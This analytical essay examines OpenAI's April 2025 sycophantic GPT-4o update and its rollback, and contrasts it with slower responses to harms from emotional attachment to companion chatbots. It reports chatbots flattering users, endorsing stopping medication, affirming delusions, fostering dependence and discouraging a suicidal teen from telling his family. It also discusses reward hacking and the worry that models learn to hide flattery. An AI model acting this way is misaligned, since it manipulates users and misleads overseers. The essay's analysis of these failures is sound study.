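# Why OpenAI reversed a flattering GPT-4o update in days while harms from attachment to companion chatbots persisted

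## The contrast and what would explain it

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, praising weak ideas and encouraging rash plans, and users mocked it in public. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the release.

Companies responded much more slowly to the harm that some people suffer from strong emotional bonds with chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI staff argued about this danger in 2020. Users of Replika, an artificial-friend app that then ran on OpenAI's technology, had written in online forums that they needed their artificial friend to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some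 harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In the years after 2020, companies changed their products in stages, often after lawsuits.

One possible commercial explanation is that customers saw the flattery and disliked it, and that companies remove what customers dislike in order to keep them. Testing this explanation requires knowing how companies shape a chatbot's manner and how they find out whether people like the result.

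### How a company adjusts a chat model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. It can then continue almost any passage, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's longer account of the April failure, describes the next two stages. Staff first train the model on example answers, written by people or by other models, that show the kind of reply they want. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

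A score of this sort is a reward signal. OpenAI combines several, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In simplified form, the total score of an answer is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is one reward signal and each w is the weight that the company gives to it. The weights can change a model's character even when every signal stays the same. Suppose that a frank answer scores 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for popularity with users, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. (The numbers are invented.) If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, and training now pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody at the company has asked for it.

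The April update added a popularity signal of this kind, based on thumbs data, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to single ChatGPT answers. These ratings are easy to collect and available immediately. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this immediacy is also a weakness, because people rate an answer before its consequences have arrived. If the advice leads to regret a month later, no rating records the regret, and training cannot trace it back to the answer that caused it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a credit-assignment problem.

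Before a release, OpenAI also runs an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one. It then compares the two groups' thumbs ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. One measure of use is the return rate, the share of users who come back within a day or a week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that by April 2025 it had become an important metric for ChatGPT. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told them that OpenAI tracks whether users return because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

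Many users surely return to a chatbot because they value it. But the return rate rises just as much when someone comes back because an evening without the chatbot has become hard to bear. An A/B test also measures only what happens while it runs.

### Flattery in one answer, attachment over weeks

OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, used the technical term "sycophancy" for answers that were "overly flattering or agreeable". Anderson and colleagues define it as unjustified agreement or endorsement, for instance where the evidence is weak or the user's plan could do harm. Together, these definitions describe a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Warmth alone is not sycophancy, since a chatbot can sympathise with a woman who is furious with her sister without agreeing that the sister is a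 monster.

People grow attached to both companion apps and general assistants. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbot products that people buy or use mainly for friendship, romance or role-play with a persistent character. Some have tens of millions of active users, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. In a survey of 2,028 British adults reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and most of these had used a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT. Many of them may never have looked for a companion. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi and Fang, 2026) argues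 that emotional support often arises by accident while someone is getting help with a task, and that a good experience makes the person more likely to turn to the AI next time.

Attachment harm is harm that comes through a user's emotional bond with a chatbot, such as dependence, isolation or distress when the chatbot changes. Research on teenagers reviewed in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) adds distorted expectations of human relationships. A bond can exist without harm, so the two need separate counts. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding transcripts that were purely role-play. They found signs of overreliance, meaning reliance that has become compulsive, has crowded out other people or has weakened the user's own judgement, in 63.2% of the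 conversations and visible harm in 10.5%. People who volunteer their chats for research may differ from other users, so these shares should not be read as rates for the apps. Still, the gap between them is wide enough that attached users should not all be counted as harmed. The wider evidence is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite some studies that link heavy use of companions to more loneliness, and others in which chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect on social health.

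Two invented exchanges show why one fault is easier to see than the other. In the first, a user writes that she wants to put her savings into a shop that sells only left shoes, and asks what could go wrong. The chatbot answers that the idea is fearless and she has a rare instinct for retail. Anyone who reads this can see what is wrong with it and post a screenshot for others to laugh at.

In the second, a man tells a chatbot late on a Monday that work was miserable. The chatbot replies that it is sorry and is here whenever he wants to talk, as a good friend might. He comes back on Tuesday, and by the third week he comes back every night. In the sixth week he mentions that he has turned down dinner with a colleague, and the chatbot tells him that it treasures their evenings together. After two months he no longer answers his friends' messages. A screenshot of the Monday reply would embarrass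 nobody, and even the reply in the sixth week looks harmless to a reader who does not know about the other fifty evenings.

The kind messages in this example resemble real ones. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, recalled their companions saying "I'm here" and encouraging them to put the relationship first. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a single supportive reply may be appropriate, but repeated replies that encourage a person to withdraw from others may strengthen overreliance on the chatbot. They therefore want safety tests to examine patterns across conversations, whereas most existing tests score one reply at a time.

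The line between the two faults is less sharp than the invented cases suggest. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had a companion that constantly asked her to reassure it of her love, which an outsider would immediately find odd. Sycophancy can also do its damage slowly. Anderson and colleagues describe users whose delusions grew over days or weeks while a chatbot kept affirming them. Flattery may also contribute to attachment, and OpenAI itself listed emotional over-reliance among the dangers of the April update. The faults differ in how much of the problem is usually visible in a single answer.

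Attachment is easier for a company to detect than for a customer, who sees one friendly reply at a time. Nguyen and colleagues looked for 14 overreliance behaviours and found that freely available language models could detect 12 of them satisfactorily in at least one set-up, though the researchers were unsure how well this would hold for behaviours that few users showed. A company that stores months of conversations could run a similar search.

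### The claim under test

The claim is that commercial pressure leads companies to fix the faults their customers can see. This requires users to notice the fault, blame the product for it, and mind enough to complain or leave. Those complaints and departures must also cost the company more than a repair would. With attachment, the process may fail at the start, because users may notice nothing wrong or may value what is harming them.

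*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which businesses that build on an AI system bear the costs of its errors. These businesses will pay more for a safer system, so the provider invests in safety in order to charge them more. Bengio and colleagues describe the opposite situation, in which harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, so companies have less reason to spend money on preventing them.

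People who work on AI safety disagree about the same question on a larger scale. Some expect that nobody will buy, or be allowed to deploy, a powerful system that cannot be trusted, so companies will have to solve the hard problems of safety to sell their products. Others reply that the market rewards systems that appear to do what users want, and that the remaining faults will be the ones users cannot detect. The chatbot cases are a small test of this disagreement, with products already on sale.

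However, people can miss a fault when rating an answer, even if it is plain in that single answer. The users who tried the flattering version in the A/B test liked it, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries they were more likely to come back to it daily. The ridicule started after the general release. Perhaps people find it harder to recognise praise as flattery when they are the ones receiving it.

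Factors other than visibility could also explain the contrast. OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o ready to restore, but no earlier version of the software can undo a bond that a user has already formed. Attached users may also defend the product. When OpenAI introduced a less validating model in August 2025, some said they felt they had lost a friend. Attachment may also bring in money, which would make fixing the problem expensive. Any of these factors could slow a company down even if every customer saw the harm clearly. The visibility explanation would be stronger if companies left hidden faults alone until someone forced them to act, and weaker if a company kept a fault its customers could see because it was profitable, or fixed a hidden one before any outsider demanded it.

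### Customer pressure and legal pressure

Before OpenAI withdrew the update, it faced customer pressure, meaning complaints, ridicule and threats to leave from users and the public, without legal force. Fortune (2025) reported that users had spent the previous week filling social media with examples of the chatbot's eagerness. OpenAI faced no legal pressure, meaning lawsuits, investigations, legislation or regulators' orders.

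Attachment to chatbots has brought considerable legal pressure. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide, and alleges that an emotionally intimate relationship with a chatbot played a part. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* covers her case and several others. Kentucky's attorney general has also sued Character.AI. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that a newly unredacted version of the state's complaint alleges the chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves.

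Not every lawsuit against a chatbot company concerns attachment, though. An outsider can recognise a message that urges self-harm as a fault, whether or not the user feels any bond with the chatbot. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication and reassured her about worrying symptoms. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it involved an older version of ChatGPT. The allegation is closer to sycophancy than to attachment, so both faults have drawn legal pressure.

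Legal and customer pressure can also overlap, since a lawsuit makes news that may drive customers away before any judge has ruled. The pressure came from customers if the company stood to lose users and reputation by doing nothing, and it was legal if the company risked a judgment, a penalty or an order. Where a company faced both at once, timing alone cannot show which one led it to act.

### What will count as a fix

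Speed is a poor measure of success if the problem comes back or the company has dealt with only part of it. A fault counts as fixed when the behaviour becomes less common and stays that way, and when the people harmed are protected.

To show that a behaviour has decreased, someone, preferably outside the company, has to measure it before and after the change. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by the end of July 2025 OpenAI had published only general summaries of its repairs and had not arranged for independent verification. For sycophancy, outsiders can at least put the same questions to two versions and compare the answers. Testing for attachment takes longer. After Character.AI had added safety measures, Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour described in the Kentucky complaint and could not. That result is mildly encouraging about single replies, but it is very little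 evidence about the effects of two months of nightly conversation.

Even after a company reduces a fault, later updates can bring it back. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year of its launch, and each involved new training. A fault is more likely to return if the company still rewards the model for the ratings, or the rate at which users come back, that encouraged it.

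Protecting the people harmed means different things for the two faults. After a burst of sycophancy, it might mean telling users that the chatbot had been validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions, so that they could reconsider decisions they had made on its advice. Georgetown Law asked whether and how OpenAI had done this. With attachment, the fix itself can do harm. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study finding that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. Nguyen and colleagues report that users of the companion app Soulmate experienced its closure as the loss of a relationship, and that some reported anxiety and trouble sleeping. A company that ended the behaviour overnight could therefore hurt the people it meant to protect. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends that designers give users both technical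 and emotional support for leaving, which takes much more work than restoring an earlier model.

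## The April 2025 update, from training to reversal

The flattering version of GPT-4o was one of many possible updates that OpenAI's engineers made, each trained slightly differently, in the hope of improving the model's science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that staff chose the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tested them on some of ChatGPT's users. The users clearly preferred one version, which employees called HH. On 25 April 2025 it became the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. OpenAI had withdrawn it by late on 29 April.

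OpenAI explained itself in a short post on 29 April, which the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called "relatively thin", and in a much fuller one on 2 May. These posts are the source of most of what outsiders know about the training, while most of what they know about the decision to launch comes from New York Times reporters, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

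### What changed in training

In its 29 April post, OpenAI gave a single cause. While adjusting GPT-4o's default personality to make the model feel more intuitive, it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model shifted towards answers that were supportive but insincere.

The post of 2 May describes a more complicated failure. Engineers at OpenAI often test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data with others the company did not list. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

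The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of what it called its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not describe what that primary signal contained.

Because the weights on reward signals are relative, a new signal takes its share from the old ones. Consider an invented case with only two signals. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs carry a share w of the total weight and the primary signal carries the rest, the totals are

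candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The candid answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66, with 20% of the weight on thumbs data, but the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, when that weight is 40%. The totals are equal when 0.7w = 0.2, at a weight of about 29%. An engineer who raised the weight from zero in small steps would see the candid answer score higher at each step below that, and could easily conclude that thumbs data was safe to use.

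The same sums show how two changes that look harmless alone can do damage together. Start with the thumbs weight at 20%. One team tries raising it to 27% and finds the candid answer still ahead, by 0.692 to 0.681. Another team improves the model's memory, so that its flattery becomes more personal and now scores a perfect 1.0 on thumbs. With the weight still at 20%, the candid answer stays ahead here too, by 0.72 to 0.68. But if the company ships both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.708 to 0.692. (These numbers are invented as well.)

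Memory may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. An exchange that circulated in April suggests how this could happen. A user asked ChatGPT whether they were among the smartest and most interesting people alive. According to the Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025), ChatGPT cited the range of the user's interests, from economic history to Japanese kitchen knives, and then said yes. Without information about a user, a model can offer only general praise. Memory is also hard to test. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, AI researcher Lambert (2025) pointed out that evaluators would have to invent users with realistic histories, and could never cover the full range of normal use.

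To explain why thumbs data would favour flattery, OpenAI said only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Lambert quotes a more specific explanation from John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who thought that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. With thumbs data, the person judging the praise is always the one who received it, whereas a hired rater has no reason to feel pleased by praise of a stranger's business plan.

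Lambert also suspected a technical problem. Users rate only a few answers, but training needs a score for every answer the model writes. He inferred that OpenAI had therefore trained a second model, a reward model, to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up, and had used its predictions as the scores. Such predictions are reliable only for answers like those people have already rated. If mildly warm answers had earned more approval than cool ones, the reward model might predict even more approval for extravagant warmth, which few people had ever seen, and training would push the chatbot towards it. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It would explain how a model could flatter people more than they like. It cannot be the whole explanation, because users tried HH itself in the A/B test and liked it.

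The two posts differ slightly on how new the use of thumbs data was. On 29 April OpenAI described it as a normal part of teaching its models, but on 2 May it called the thumbs signal an addition made in this update. Willison was surprised that the company had apparently never used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Users' preferences had also shaped GPT-4o by other routes. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices. The posts are compatible if OpenAI had already used thumbs data in some other part of its training and gave it a separate reward signal only in April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH after the launch concluded that its training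 had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

Some critics thought that no choice of weights would have been safe. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that reinforcement learning always pushes a model toward shortcuts to its reward. A model rewarded for solving mathematics problems may cheat at them, which he considered tolerable, but when the reward comes from users, the shortcut is to manipulate their minds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this argument in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* and mostly agrees with it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the same post, more cautiously called any use of thumbs-up data risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

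### The checks before launch

OpenAI tested its candidates with offline evaluations, safety evaluations, an A/B test and hands-on testing by experts. Only the hands-on testers had doubts about the candidate called HH.

OpenAI had a broad range of offline evaluations, which are sets of prompts that staff use to score a model without involving customers. They covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and HH generally did well, even on those that tested behaviour. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, even though the company's own rules forbade it. Georgetown Law quotes the instruction "don't be sycophantic" from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should act. According to the Model Spec, the assistant should be a firm sounding board for ideas rather than a sponge that doles out praise.

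In April 2025, OpenAI had no launch test for flattery or for attachment. It could have had one for flattery, since its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022 and Georgetown Law points to two collections of test questions that anyone can download. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI was already working on its own tests but had not finished them. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a chatbot copies the user's manner, but had not yet made this research part of its launch process.

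The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on the harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help, and also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Flattery mostly fell outside both categories, because a flattered user is not malicious and most flattery happens in conversations about school essays and business plans. OpenAI also measured some kinds of misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, but it used the results more to track progress than to block releases. Georgetown Law lists OpenAI's recent cuts to its safety staff and testing time among the causes of the failure. The cuts may have contributed, but running the same tests for longer would not have revealed a fault that they did not cover.

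OpenAI then ran an A/B test, its only check on how customers would react. HH did very well on users' preferences and, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, on the daily return rate.

The A/B test was a weak safeguard against flattery because it partly repeated the training. OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged it on the same kind of ratings, among other measures. If those ratings favour flattery, then flattery improves the model's results in both training and testing.

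The public soon hated what the testers had liked. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a possible explanation from Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. Piper compared HH to New Coke, a sweeter recipe that Coca-Cola introduced in 1985 after it won taste tests. The company soon had to bring back the old recipe alongside it. People may prefer one sip of something sweet, or one flattering answer, and be sick of it by the end of the week. Goldman (2025), a reporter at Fortune, described something similar in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. She enjoyed it when ChatGPT called the material in an outline "amazing" and "a game-changer", until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

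Another possibility is that the complaints came from a different group of people. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about AI, noted that developers on Twitter do not represent most of OpenAI's users, and thought it plausible that the average user loved the validation. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy*, published the same week, also said that many users seemed to like it. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's Model Behavior team, said that some people had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-filled manner and found it useful for brainstorming.

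If Piper was right that customers in general were turning against HH, the reversal supports the idea that companies fix what their customers dislike. In Goedecke's explanation, OpenAI instead withdrew a model that most customers were happy with, because a vocal minority had embarrassed it. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the thumbs ratings and return rates from the days when everyone had HH. It has said only that it watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend and found that the model's behaviour was not meeting expectations.

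An average rating can also hide rare but serious harm. If a model pleases 99 people slightly more and encourages one person to do something dangerous, its average rating may still rise. The person in danger may even help raise it, since someone told by a chatbot that he is a prophet could well click thumbs-up.

### The warning that lost

The remaining check was what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Before each launch, experienced staff spend a good deal of time talking to the new model to look for problems that don't show up in the numbers. Some of them said that HH felt slightly off.

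OpenAI wrote that the hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers had worried more about the change in tone and style. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remembered a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had told colleagues that HH was off, too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

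Both accounts could be accurate if the expert testers were vaguer in their formal reports than on Slack. But they suggest different failures. OpenAI described a vague sense of unease that it did not know how to interpret, while the employees said the testers had identified the fault before any customer complained and the company launched anyway.

According to the employees, Model Behavior objected to HH's strong tendency to keep conversations going as well as to its flattery. The public mostly noticed the flattery. The screenshots that journalists reprinted over the next few days showed extravagant praise or approval of bad ideas, and a tendency to prolong conversations is much harder to show in a screenshot.

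OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update, in its words, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", when the evaluations and the A/B test looked good. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. A week later it called this the wrong decision, but did not say who had made it. Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the release and what scores a model needed to pass, and had found no public answer by the end of July.

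Lambert had some sympathy for OpenAI. He estimated that a company like it checks hundreds of signals before a release, and thought that researchers trust a measurement over a gut feeling almost by instinct. With so many numbers, it is easy to believe they cover everything. Mowshowitz was much less sympathetic. His *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* proposed giving the testers a veto. If they say something feels wrong, the company should at least have to find out what it is before launching.

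Lambert was surprised by how many respected people in AI believed that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and reversed the change only because of the reaction. He disagreed and attributed the episode to errors in training and testing. He had talked with people who train model behaviour at several companies, and he said that keeping users hooked was not remotely on their minds.

The New York Times account complicates this defence but does not contradict it. Even if the people who train a model never think about return rates, a company that trains many versions and picks the one that brings users back most often will tend to end up with a model that is good at bringing users back. In this case the trainers had also rewarded answers that users liked, so the selection could favour whichever version had best learned to give such answers.

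OpenAI had run into this problem before. In an October 2024 Financial Times interview, quoted in The Star, Jang described an earlier version of ChatGPT that refused requests and preached at people. Her team tried to replace these annoying habits with cheerful ones, but the model became "maybe overly friendly", she said.

### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began to release HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, called the model "super engaging" and said the company had never shipped an update to its main GPT-4o line so quickly (Neowin, *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality*, 2025). OpenAI published no new test scores because it considered the improvements hard to quantify.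 In its release notes, it described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes.

Complaints arrived the same day. On Friday a user on X wrote that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and promised to fix it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quotes him admitting that the model "glazes too much", internet slang for flattering. "Lately" probably referred in part to the version before HH, since *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) had reported on 22 April that users found the March version too eager to please.

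Over the weekend, people posted many examples on Reddit and X. When one user presented a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a joke gift, ChatGPT called the idea genius and, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), suggested investing $30,000 in it. Another user asked, in deliberately terrible spelling, what his IQ was. ChatGPT estimated 130 to 145, which would put him above at least 98% of people.

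These users were deliberately writing prompts to expose the model's flattery, and the responses publicized the problem very effectively. Anyone who doubted a screenshot could type in a silly question and check the response, though results varied. When a journalist whose article appeared in The Star asked a similar question about being among the most interesting people alive, ChatGPT said only "one of the most interesting people I know", although OpenAI may have already patched the model by then.

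Other examples were more serious. Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, describes a Reddit user who said ChatGPT approved of their coming off their medication. The chatbot reportedly wrote, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on the case. Nolan describes a screenshot in which a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful". It is hard to tell from a screenshot whether the user was sincere, and in at least one case VentureBeat cites, the user was only pretending to have paranoid delusions. But the model had no reliable way to distinguish pretence from delusion either, so a person who really was deluded might have received the same answer.

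Well-known people in the industry also raised concerns. Shear warned that a model trained to please people becomes dangerous when honesty would make it less popular, and said other companies' chatbots had the same problem. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reposted warnings about psychological manipulation. Connor Leahy, who campaigns on the risks of AI, said the number of strangers emailing him universal theories of intelligence and consciousness rose at least tenfold when the update came out. This is one person's anecdote, but it suggests that some users were taking the praise seriously while others were laughing at it.

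A few critics worried about what OpenAI would learn from the ridicule. Harlan Stewart, who worked in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thought people were upset only because GPT-4o was so bad at flattery, and he expected a more skilful flatterer to be much harder to catch. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that training a model to stop flattering people may instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". If they are right, public complaints will lead companies to remove obvious flattery first and may leave subtler flattery in place.

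On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though parts of it were very good. He promised that some fixes would come that day and others during the week. Late that night OpenAI made the first by changing the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation, which users normally do not see. Such a change takes effect quickly because the model itself stays the same.

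A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the prompt before and after the change, and Willison published a comparison. An instruction to "match the user's vibe" had been replaced with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Many readers, including Willison at first, concluded that the old wording had caused the trouble. OpenAI later said it had not, and other observers pointed out that the phrase had been in the prompt since long before HH. The new prompt was a stopgap while the company prepared the rollback.

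The flattery came from training, which had changed the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers (distinct from the weights on reward signals). Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said at the time that once training has made a model sycophantic, a company cannot simply switch the behaviour off with an instruction. Jang said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit shortly after the rollback that system prompts were too blunt a tool for subtle behaviour, such as disagreeing with someone gracefully.

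By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. On Monday 28 April the teams behind ChatGPT met in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices to work out what had gone wrong. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled thinking they had to solve it "frickin' quickly". Engineers began restoring the previous version that day. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. On Tuesday Altman announced that OpenAI had finished the rollback for free users and hoped to finish it for paying users later that day. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) confirms that all users had the older model by late Tuesday.

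At the end of its 2 May post, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test looked good. It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would also announce its updates, even subtle ones of the kind it had expected HH to be, and describe their known limitations. In the earlier post, it had said it was revising how it used feedback, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

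Mowshowitz welcomed much of this but noted that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward signal and use them only to evaluate models. The company had promised to look harder for sycophancy, but it could still train models with a reward that encourages it.

### What OpenAI gave up, and what it could go back to

OpenAI chose HH partly because people had come back to it more often in testing, then withdrew it within days. This counts against the simplest cynical view of AI companies, that they will keep anything that raises usage.

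It is hard to say how large the sacrifice was, because OpenAI has published no figures for HH's advantage. The advantage may also have been temporary. The A/B test could not show whether people would keep returning after months of constant praise, or after their friends had started to make fun of it. A company that expected the gain to vanish would lose little by giving it up. But HH had other strengths to lose, and Lambert wondered whether it might have been a better assistant for most purposes, and hopeless only for personal reflection and debate.

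The complaints seem to have changed which evidence OpenAI acted on. Before the launch, it gave the A/B test more weight than Model Behavior's objection. Three days after it, the company acted on much the same objection, although the A/B result had not changed. By then outsiders were raising it in public, with screenshots, and ignoring it had become embarrassing. Staff who had been uneasy about HH may have found it much easier to be heard.

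OpenAI could also act quickly because it could restore the previous version, which employees called GG, without training anything new. GG had faults of its own, but it had been running since late March, and the company knew that it worked for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI had released HH only in ChatGPT and not yet to the outside developers who build products on its models, so their software did not depend on it. Even users who adored HH had been using it for less than a week.

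## What the rollback left in place

On 29 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling GPT-4o back from HH to the previous version, GG. Altman had just complained about both versions, posting that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count GG among the sycophantic versions. They reported that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

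OpenAI told users little of this. In its post of 2 May, the company said they now had a version with "more balanced responses". It acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but did not mention that Altman's criticism had also covered the restored version.

The restored version of GPT-4o was probably more balanced than the update it replaced. After the rollback, a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, and it answered that there was no evidence that any human was a literal deity. But people had been embarrassing OpenAI with very similar questions all week, so any improvement would show there first. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler agreed that OpenAI should have had a test for sycophancy, but wondered what it would have shown.

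OpenAI published some measurements in August, when it released GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. After the rollback, it had restrained GG with a revised system prompt. It trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy by scoring answers for it and using the score as a reward signal, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety testing. In the invented example with two reward signals, the flattering answer won by 0.72 to 0.64, so a penalty for flattery of more than 0.08 would have reversed the result.

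OpenAI then compared the two models on a fixed set of realistic messages that could draw out bad answers. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users, which means the GPT-4o in use that summer gave them three to four times as often.

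These are OpenAI's own figures, and they may make GPT-5 look better than it is because the company had trained it on a score much like the one reported. HH also has no score on this test. The rollback removed most of the excess if HH would have scored 0.6, but little of it if HH would have scored 0.2.

### Harm before and after HH

In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these emails first alerted the company to the new behaviour.

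The reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Some people used it every day through the spring and summer, for many hours at a time.

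HH was available for less than a week, so it cannot have caused crises that built up over months. But the count does not prove that GG caused them, because some of these people might have become ill without a chatbot. Journalists found the cases one by one, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. OpenAI could have searched for such cases more systematically, but its investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and had not yet started looking for signs of distress.

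One of the people who died was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he began talking with it about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. They reported that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. These conversations began weeks before OpenAI released HH, so the company would have faced this case even without that release.

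His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents also allege OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

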